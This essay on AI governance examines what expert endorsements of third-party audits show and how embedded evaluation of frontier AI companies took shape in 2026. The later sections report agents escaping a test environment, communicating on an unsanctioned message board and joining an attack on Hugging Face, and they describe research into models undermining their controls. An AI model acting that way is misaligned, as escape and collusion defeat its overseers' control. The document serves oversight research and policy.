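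Suppose ten colleagues all privately doubt a measure. Two of them would object if one other person did. The third would need two others, the fourth three, and so on up to the last, who would need all nine others. Nobody objects, so the measure appears to have unanimous support. If one of the first two then speaks up anyway, the other follows, then the third, and soon all ten are objecting. Kuran used this model to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

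Before anyone speaks up, each expert in a group may wrongly think that the others are convinced. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and AI researchers have made similar mistakes about their own field. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their analysis covers 327 researchers, about 5% of those who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues. Respondents said whether they agreed with controversial statements and predicted how many of their colleagues would. A large majority rejected the claim that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues accepted it. They also greatly underestimated how many wanted to draw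 more on neighbouring disciplines.

These respondents rejected a view that they thought many colleagues held, so mistaken ideas about what colleagues think may do little to distort anonymous answers. Such mistakes seem more likely to affect what people say under their own names.

### What does a signature show?

Strategic answering means choosing an answer for the effect it will have. An expert who thinks companies need some outside check might strongly agree with one they consider badly designed, because a lukewarm rating would weaken the case for having any. A company employee might agree with a mild measure, hoping to avoid a harsher one. A rating on a scale doesn't show such reasons, but people who sign open letters can be asked for theirs.

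In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks from AI, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. It drew over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 of them in conversation with the students. Hardly any expected a pause when they signed, and several doubted that a pause was the right step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. Many wanted regulators, developers and the public to pay attention to the speed of AI development, and one thought that the letter gave companies cover for being cautious.

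This was a student course paper, and only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, so it doesn't show how common such reasons were among all the signatories. All 37 people who replied thought AI development was going too fast, and their signatures expressed that worry, but many of them were not endorsing a six-month pause.

The signatories of a more recent letter asked for less. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier models signed it on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had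 talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later if it became necessary.

Wildeford's account is second-hand, but it fits the letter, which does not call for any company to slow down now. Even if every signatory is sincere, it would be a mistake to read the letter as 1,134 votes for a slowdown. Signing was presumably safe for Anthropic staff, since their chief executive had also signed. Loyalty to an employer is less likely to explain the list as a whole, because it includes people from rival companies.

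### Were the 2023 respondents sincere?

The survey by Schuett and colleagues was anonymous, which should have weakened any pressure to conform, but it offered little protection against acquiescence. All 50 statements recommended a safety or governance practice, so a respondent who agreed out of habit would look the same as one who believed every statement. The typical respondent also spent only seconds on each statement, and none of the statements mentioned a drawback that might have made people stop and think.

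The ratings did vary, however, from 98% agreement for several practices to 42% for notifying other companies before deployment. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, a general framework for handling an organisation's risks, instead of politely agreeing. People who were only being agreeable would not have produced this pattern. But a bias could still have raised every score by a similar amount, leaving the ranking of the practices about right and all the percentages too high.

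If experts answered strategically, their answers might differ by employer. Company staff had the highest reported mean overall, perhaps because they were endorsing their own employers' practices. However, the item scores in the survey's appendix don't reproduce this difference. Averaged over all 50 items, they are about 1.42 for company staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, so company staff have no lead over academics that needs explaining.

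| Practice | Company staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party model audits | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Pause if a model shows dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Let other companies' researchers scrutinise models | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Company staff were less supportive of pausing and of notifying governments, as one would expect if they were protecting their employers. But they were much more supportive of letting rivals' researchers examine their models, which can hardly be in a company's commercial interest. All these differences may be due to chance, since each of the two smaller groups had only 11 people (fewer on the optional last item).

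All three groups gave audits almost the same score, which is some reason to think they meant it, because their interests are quite different. We can work out from the published figures that the one respondent who disagreed about audits worked at an AI company. The 25 company ratings have a mean of 1.80 and a standard error of 0.13, which fits 22 strong agreements, two mild ones and one mild disagreement. Without a dissenter, the standard error would be about 0.08. We don't know whether that person doubted that audits would work or disliked the burden they would place on the company.

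### Promises and conduct

Companies have also endorsed safety practices by promising to follow them, and outsiders can check some of those promises. Executives make the promises, rather than the staff who answer surveys, so a broken promise doesn't show that any expert was insincere. But it is some evidence of how well stated support for a practice predicts its adoption.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House since 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. For the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%,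 and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies made further commitments, including a promise to publish a framework for managing severe risks. Eight of them had still not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The other twelve had, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found many of their commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether the companies had kept them.

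Companies can also change a promise after making it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks and tracked each commitment. Of the substantive changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% at all. They failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

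The 75% makes the trend look worse than it was because it leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, additions and strengthenings slightly outnumber the losses. Language models did most of the coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The study also measures companies' promises rather than their actions. Still, one of its examples is directly relevant to outside scrutiny. An early version of OpenAI's framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned the change.

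### How could a survey detect insincere agreement?

List experiments are the obvious tool for detecting social desirability bias, but no one appears to have published one on AI experts. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025) comes fairly close. It used indirect questions to survey 214 academics who use generative AI, on the grounds that direct questions, such as whether AI is necessary, invite cautious or flattering answers. But the respondents were not necessarily experts on AI.

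The main obstacle is sample size. Sehgal and colleagues needed nearly 2,000 people to get an estimate accurate to within about 4.5 percentage points. With 51 respondents, the same design would have a margin of error of about 28 points, too wide to distinguish 98% support from 75%. The method also assumes that respondents count truthfully and that the sensitive statement does not change how they answer the others, as *Hidden Topics* (2026) explains in applying it to AI models.

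Acquiescence is easier to test in a small group. A researcher could ask half the experts whether companies should commission audits before deploying powerful models, and the other half whether companies should be free to deploy them unaudited. If the 98% reflects belief, hardly anyone in the second half will agree.

Forced choices would address both problems. An expert who is asked whether a company should spend a given sum on an outside audit or on better security has no statement to agree with and no obviously virtuous option. However, *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* found a forced-choice questionnaire less reliable than a graded scale with the same number of items. Michael and colleagues left out the neutral option, so respondents had to lean one way or the other, but they did not have to give anything up.

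Endorsements are most convincing when they require the endorser to give something up. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Keeping that promise would mean giving up some of the company's secrecy. Individual experts could face a smaller version of the same test. Michael and colleagues donated $10 for each participant to a charity that the participant chose from a short list. Researchers surveying experts about AI interventions could let them divide real money between audits and other safety work, then compare their choices with what they had said they supported.

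## How can everyone agree on a phrase and disagree on the measure?

Suppose 50 out of 51 competent, independent and sincere experts say companies should commission third-party audits. Each of the 50 may have pictured a different kind of audit. Their endorsements establish only that each of them thinks some version is good, whereas robustness requires a single version to be good under every plausible worldview. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as everyone in a family can want a pet without all wanting the same one.

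### Three experts and three kinds of audit

In an invented example of how wide the gap can be, experts A, B and C consider three versions of an audit. In version 1, the company picks its auditor and controls what the auditor publishes. In version 2, the auditor gets deep access to the company's models and records and can publish freely. In version 3, a government agency examines each powerful model, and the company needs the agency's licence to release it. Each number is how much good or harm an expert expects from a version, compared with having no audits.

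| Version of "audit" | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Company picks the auditor and controls publication | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| 2. Deep access and free publication | −3 | +3 | +1 |
| 3. State licence | −1 | +1 | −2 |

A thinks that AI companies generally want to find their own faults and that the greatest danger is theft or misuse of their models. A considers version 1 useful because engineers will speak frankly to an auditor their company trusts. In A's view, version 2 would let more people see secrets that a hostile government might steal, and the published findings could help attackers. A also thinks a licence would protect the secrets better, but would delay careful companies while reckless ones abroad carried on.

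B thinks commercial pressure leads companies to hide bad news. An auditor that wants another contract may approve a dangerous model, and regulators may then relax, which would be worse than having no audit. Outsiders who can look at everything and publish what they find would be much harder to silence. A licensing agency would help a little, though B expects the industry to lobby it.

C thinks almost any technical check by outsiders will catch something, no matter who controls the report. But C doubts a government agency could keep up with the technology, and expects licensing to lock in today's tests and protect the largest companies from competition.

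All three experts hold defensible views, and they can sincerely agree that companies should commission audits. But every row of the table contains a minus sign, so no version is robustly good even across these three worldviews. Versions 1 and 2 each have two supporters and a total of +1, so someone forced to choose could reasonably pick either. Version 3 has one supporter, but a legislature that adopted it could truthfully say that the experts had unanimously supported audits.

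The result also depends on how the experts read the question, even if their beliefs about audits stay the same. Suppose they think companies or governments are equally likely to adopt each version. Then A expects (2 − 3 − 1)/3, or about −0.7, from audits, while B expects about +0.7 and C expects 0. All three endorse audits if they each rate the version they would choose, but only B does if they rate what they expect to get on average.

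Unanimity also becomes more likely as a phrase covers more versions of a measure. Suppose each expert has an even chance of liking each version, independent of their views on the others, and endorses the phrase if they like at least one. With *k* versions, the expected share of experts who endorse the phrase is 1 − (½)ᵏ, or 88% for three versions and 98% for six, even though only half the experts, on average, like each version. The real share would be lower because opinions on different versions are correlated. For example, someone who trusts auditors will probably like several kinds of audit.

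When a proposal leaves a detail open, experts don't always assume the version they like best. Schuett and colleagues found only moderate support, a mean of 1.1 out of 2, for registering large training runs with "an appropriate state actor". They deliberately didn't specify the actor, and they suspect that respondents were unsure who it would be.

Another of their statements recommends that companies publish the results of outside scrutiny, or summaries of them, "unless this would unduly reveal proprietary information or itself produce significant risk". A and B could both agree with this even if A expects companies to withhold nearly everything and B expects them to withhold almost nothing. The mean score for this statement was 1.4, compared with 1.8 for audits, but neither score measures how much the respondents wanted companies to publish.

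### Why people agree on vague terms

Scholars of law, organisations and public policy have studied agreements that leave something open, and they don't regard every gap as a defect. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how people in legal disputes settle a case by agreeing on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling their deeper disagreements. If they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two judges might agree that a landlord must return a deposit, for example, although one cares about fairness and the other about giving landlords the right incentives.

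People can also do the reverse and agree on an abstraction while disagreeing about particulars. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein writes that people making a constitution rely on agreement about abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, while people living under an existing one rely on agreement about particular doctrines and practices. Both kinds of agreement are "incompletely theorized", but people can use only the second to decide what to do in a given case.

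In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that clarity is a poor standard for judging how people communicate in organisations, because people often have conflicting goals and a vague statement can serve them better than a precise one. Such "strategic ambiguity" lets people with different views work together, which Eisenberg calls "unified diversity", and makes it easier for an organisation to change. It also preserves privileged positions. This matters for audits because the company that commissions an audit is well placed to fill in the details a rule leaves open.

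Vagueness in one document can help an organisation, while vagueness in another harms it. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) describes a cooperative whose vague job descriptions made key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis. Its bylaws were also vague, but that let members reinterpret its goals and make the changes it needed to become solvent. An audit requirement seems closer to a job description than to a statement of goals, because staff need to know which files to hand over and auditors need to know whether they can publish what they find.

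In 1995, the political scientist Richard Matland proposed that the way officials carry out a public policy depends on how ambiguous it is and how much conflict surrounds it. If a policy is clear and uncontroversial, officials can mostly follow instructions, which Matland calls administrative implementation. If it is clear but disputed, implementation is political, and power largely decides the outcome. If it is vague but uncontroversial, implementation is experimental, and people try different approaches and can learn from them. If it is vague and disputed, implementation is symbolic, and what happens in each place depends on which local coalition is strongest.

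If the respondents disagree as A, B and C do, their 98% endorsement of audits hides plenty of conflict. Audits then only look like a case for experiment, where the idea is vague but hardly anyone opposes it. Agreement on the phrase has postponed the conflict until somebody has to write the auditor's contract, and the people negotiating that contract may have very different bargaining power from the people who answered the survey.

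England's National Health Service had a similar experience with 50 pilot schemes that it began funding in 2015 to test new ways of organising care. Officials let local teams design their own services but also wanted standard models that the rest of the country could copy. Few people objected to either aim at first. But the teams' services varied so much that no standard model emerged. Officials increasingly judged the teams by a few national measures, such as emergency admissions, that the teams had not always set out to change.

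### What happened with AI ethics principles

AI ethics has already been through a period of broad agreement on general terms. In the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of statements of principle. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 of these documents to find out whether a global agreement was emerging. They identified eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. The most common were transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

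Under these headings, the documents differed in how they interpreted each principle, why they considered it important, whom or what they applied it to, and how they proposed to implement it. For some, transparency meant disclosing source code, while for others it meant disclosing how a system used data, what its limitations were, or how much money had gone into AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits as a way to achieve transparency, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions.

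Some of the proposed measures conflict. Larger and more varied datasets might make an AI system less biased, but Jobin and colleagues point out that collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data. Someone who endorses both fairness and privacy may not discover the conflict until they have to decide whether to collect the data.

The convergence may also come partly from how the ideas were grouped. Jobin and colleagues put explainability, disclosure, communication and several other ideas under "transparency", and ideas ranging from non-discrimination to access and redress under "justice". This is a normal way to summarise 84 documents, but it means that the 73 counted under transparency don't necessarily use the same word, let alone recommend the same policy.

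Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that this kind of consensus is no reason to celebrate. Words like "fairness" and "dignity" have several conflicting meanings, each of which a reasonable person could hold, and the conflict becomes visible only when people turn the words into requirements and test them. So consensus on a principle does not justify the requirements people later derive from it, and each step of the derivation needs its own justification. Likewise, agreement that companies should commission audits does not support a rule that auditors may publish without permission.

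Medicine also relies on broad principles, such as respect for a patient's autonomy. But Mittelstadt notes that doctors have turned those principles into working rules through ethics committees, licensing bodies and a long record of difficult cases. AI development had nothing comparable in 2019. So broad principles can evidently work if there are institutions to interpret them and deal with people who break them.

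Other researchers later reached similar conclusions. *From What to How* (2019) finds agreement on basic principles from Europe to China, but calls it fragile because the sets of principles have gaps and use slightly different terms. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) compares Chinese and European principles and objects to the field's "presumed consensualism". *Ethics of AI* (2021), a literature review, reports that technology firms follow ethical guidelines as they themselves understand them. By 2022 the difference between principles and practice had become a research topic in its own right, and *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) set out to analyse it country by country.

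"Third-party audit" is a more definite term than "fairness", so this history may exaggerate the problem. A, B and C agree on what "audit" means, but they could read the same three audit contracts and still disagree about which ones would do good. A survey designer could therefore remove much of the ambiguity by writing longer questions, but that would not be enough for a concept like dignity.

### What vague agreement is good for

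The case for agreeing first and working out the details later is strong, because people who had to settle every question of theory before acting would hardly ever act. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply Sunstein's idea to two groups in AI policy, one focused mainly on present harms and the other on long-term risks. They suggest that the groups set aside their theoretical disagreements when these look intractable and a practical problem is urgent. For example, one group might want researchers to take more care over what they publish because language models could spread misinformation, and the other because it fears the open development of much more advanced AI. The two groups could work together on publication norms without first resolving that difference.

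Such cooperation has worked on larger questions. Stix and Maas say that incompletely theorized agreement made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They also expect policymakers to deal more easily with a community that offers joint proposals. A policy that people support for different reasons need not depend on one forecast of AI progress, so it may stay useful for longer.

Leaving the details open also gives people time to learn. Schuett and colleagues describe a simple sequence in which companies experiment with different practices, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on them, and legislators eventually write the standards into law. They meant their survey mainly to help best practices emerge. In 2023 nobody had good criteria for auditing a model, so a detailed requirement might have committed everyone to poor methods. *From What to How* also notes that people would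 find it harder to design AI systems together without a shared framework, even if their agreement on it is fragile.

How much of this applies to audits depends on what people have agreed about. They may agree on a practice but not on the reasons for it, in which case one row of the table has a plus sign in every column. If A, B and C all supported the same written contract for different reasons, their agreement would be evidence, though not proof, that the contract is robustly good.

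People may also agree on a word without agreeing on a practice, so that each of them supports some version of the practice but no version has everyone's support. Sunstein's 1995 account does not cover this case, because it is about people who agree on particulars. Stix and Maas explicitly warn against it. They contrast a certification scheme that uses named safety tests with a general call for responsible AI development. They describe agreement on the latter as a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", in which people stop discussing their disagreements openly and get no policy in return. Some of their own examples, such as policies against AI-enabled disinformation, would need much more detail to avoid this.

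Sunstein's account of constitutions offers some support for agreeing only on a word. The people who write "freedom of speech" into a constitution don't know everything it will protect. But courts usually decide that later, and people who lose a case generally accept the ruling. If A, B and C had a body they all trusted to choose among the three versions, their agreement on "audits" would commit them to accept its choice. Without such a body, the agreement commits them to very little, though it may still lead them to negotiate.

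Stix and Maas acknowledge that even agreement on a definite practice may break down later, because nobody has worked out when each side would withdraw. A and C, for instance, both favour version 1, but if a company's chosen auditor leaked its secrets, A would probably turn against the arrangement and C might not. Early agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to something better. Stix and Maas accept these risks because they consider the problems urgent, though they recognise that others may dispute the urgency.

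### Ranking the versions

To find out what experts have agreed on, a researcher can ask each of them to rank several concrete versions of the audit, with "no audit" among the options. A would rank version 1 first, then no audit, version 3 and version 2. B would rank version 2 first, then version 3, no audit and version 1. C would rank versions 1 and 2 joint first, then no audit, then version 3. Without the "no audit" option, the researcher would learn that B likes version 1 least but not that B thinks it does harm.

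The next step is to count how many respondents rank each version above "no audit". In the example, two of the three respondents do so for version 1, two for version 2, and one for version 3, although all three endorse the phrase. If the 2023 respondents had ranked versions and close to 98% had placed the same version above "no audit", they would have agreed on a practice. If the most popular version had reached only 60%, much of the 98% agreement would have been due to the open wording.

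The descriptions would have to specify at least who picks the auditor, what the auditor can see, who controls publication, and whether a bad finding stops the release. Two settings for each would make 16 versions, too many for an 11-minute survey. If each of 51 respondents compared a random five of them with "no audit", each version would get about 16 judgements, and the margin of error on its support would be around 25 percentage points. It would be better to have everyone rank the same four or five versions that companies or legislators are considering. The researcher should also ask which version each respondent expects companies to adopt, since someone may support audits in general but expect companies to adopt a version they think is harmful.

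More detailed questions would probably get more "I don't know" answers. Schuett and colleagues got unusually many on two statements that named particular standards or frameworks as examples, and they think the examples may have been too specific. Such answers would be informative here. If an expert supports audits but can't tell whether any of the described versions would be better than none, they have endorsed an aim but haven't yet judged a measure that a company could carry out.

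## What does a "third-party audit" require once someone has to carry it out?

In the autumn of 2026 several AI companies began to let outside auditors in, and somebody had to write the contracts. A contract has to settle at least seven matters that the 2023 survey item left open:

1. Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?
2. Does the auditor examine a model, the company that built it, or both?
3. When does the audit take place?
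4. What standard does the auditor apply?
5. What can the auditor see, and which staff can they talk to?
6. Who controls what the public gets to read?
7. What happens if the auditor finds something bad?

Supporters of audits disagree about most of these questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed answers. It defines an audit of a leading AI company as rigorous outside verification of the company's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access" to non-public information. The paper's 48 authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that evaluate AI models and would do some of this work. According to a note on authorship, only Brundage answers for every claim, so the paper doesn't count as 48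 endorsements of even this definition.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

When companies show outsiders non-public information, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues point out that these contracts let a company influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what comes out. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and industry, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

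People from the assurance business put more weight on professional credentials. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues for minimum qualifications, independent review of the auditors' own work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai is also wary of firms that judge safety controls they helped to design. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably benefit from these rules. Desai concedes that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

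For technical evaluators, the harder problem may be social ties. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. Such ties are a real drawback of drawing auditors from a small field. But strict rules could exclude many of the people who understand the most advanced models well enough to audit them, since many of these people presumably have friends or former colleagues who build the models.

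### What to examine, when, and against what

The statement that 98% of respondents endorsed in 2023 was about auditing models before deployment. Some specialist evaluators now think this is the wrong thing to audit and the wrong time to do it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against relying on tests of a model's final version shortly before release. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before the public can. The danger also depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs.

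Apollo Research's main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says a test of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A law that copied the survey's wording would therefore have required an audit too late to catch the incident, though an audit before release might still be better than none.

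Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its software, computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. An accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, so they recommend periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. This work is closer to that of a permanent inspectorate than to a single report commissioned for each model.

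The standard for an audit can be the company's own promises, the law or the industry's best practice. The company's promises are the easiest standard to use, though a company that promises little can pass without much effort. Using them can still lead to disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines how Anthropic assessed the danger of AI systems that speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set itself as an early warning. An auditor asked to check only the overall risk level would have confirmed Anthropic's conclusion without telling readers that the threshold might have been crossed.

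### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how much each auditor has to take the company's word for. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Recommended baseline for all leading developers |
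| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a fuller view of company-level risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A clean report at level 1 roughly means the auditor found nothing seriously wrong in what the company chose to show. At level 4 it would also mean the company wasn't hiding anything important. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusions, so a company can't reach a higher level by being safer. A level 4 auditor could conclude with great confidence that a model is dangerous.

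If the survey's respondents had level 4 in mind, they endorsed an audit that nobody can yet carry out, and if they meant level 1, they endorsed one that a dishonest company might pass.

### What the law requires

Legislators have had to use more precise language than survey designers, but they have also left most of the seven matters unsettled. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, see momentum towards mandatory audits and related assessments in recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union, and in proposed federal legislation for frontier AI companies. They also find that what auditors are entitled to remains unresolved. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls for appropriate access for outside evaluators but does not define how much is appropriate.

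California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach began inside an evaluation, and Goyal and colleagues report that it did not trigger the requirement. OpenAI therefore had considerable freedom to decide how outsiders would investigate the breach.

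Three METR researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. That is at most 18 person-days of work on an attack that involved hundreds of AI agents. The researchers could address only seven questions, which both sides had agreed on in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

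The investigation was narrow, but METR still reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. An audit with a narrow scope can therefore reveal a good deal about the questions it covers, but it can't rule out problems outside them. A reader who sees only the words "independent investigation" may not notice that limit.

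### September 2026: pledges and a White House accord

The breach and the worry that followed led to much bigger promises. In a September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Gyges quotes the passage in full). The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared the arrangement with banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

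An outside assessor who works inside an AI company in this way is called an embedded evaluator. The banking comparison overstates the evaluator's power. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Gyges notes that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. Amodei wanted every frontier company to make the same commitment, which would at least make it more noticeable if one withdrew.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a programme to test models and their safeguards, led by Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report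 it, and that nobody had settled how to fund them.

Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. A large consulting firm is less likely than a small non-profit to depend on one client. However, Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has some commercial reason to want AI to look safe.

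OpenAI published its own expectations for assessors four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas and seven principles, and that it wanted time to fix problems before anyone published them. Security researchers often give companies such a delay because attackers could use a flaw that is still open. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that managers ignored a warning. Publishing that wouldn't help an attacker much, and the delay would mainly give the company time to prepare its response.

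On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes four voluntary steps, including internal and external reviews. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the plan's other name, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and quotes its call for "robust internal controls".

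The Accord's signatories, like the survey's respondents, agreed that there should be outside scrutiny. The companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, who would assess whether their internal controls work. Desai observes that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. If an assessor finds a problem, the company's own team deals with it, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the response.

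### October and November: METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic was the first to put the pledge into practice. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also said that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models, including the ways such tests can go wrong, and that they need to be independent, so they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

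Journalists described the publication terms differently. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR's six evaluators could publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic could require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both descriptions were accurate, so Anthropic could not stop METR from announcing a conclusion but could remove the evidence readers would need to check it.

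The first big test came three weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

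These terms make a redacted report more useful because readers know roughly where the gaps are. Readers still have to trust METR about the redacted evidence. That trust matters a lot here because METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, and outsiders have no way to check.

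Even so, people seem to have learned something new from the assessment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions it as having raised concern about how close the leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. A company that wanted only favourable publicity would be unlikely to have allowed its publication.

### November: OpenAI's pilot

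On 16 November OpenAI named four outside groups for its own programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They were Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Each group has a different task:

- **Apollo Research** is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
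- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run it can set its own priorities.
- **Transluce** is reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire** is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

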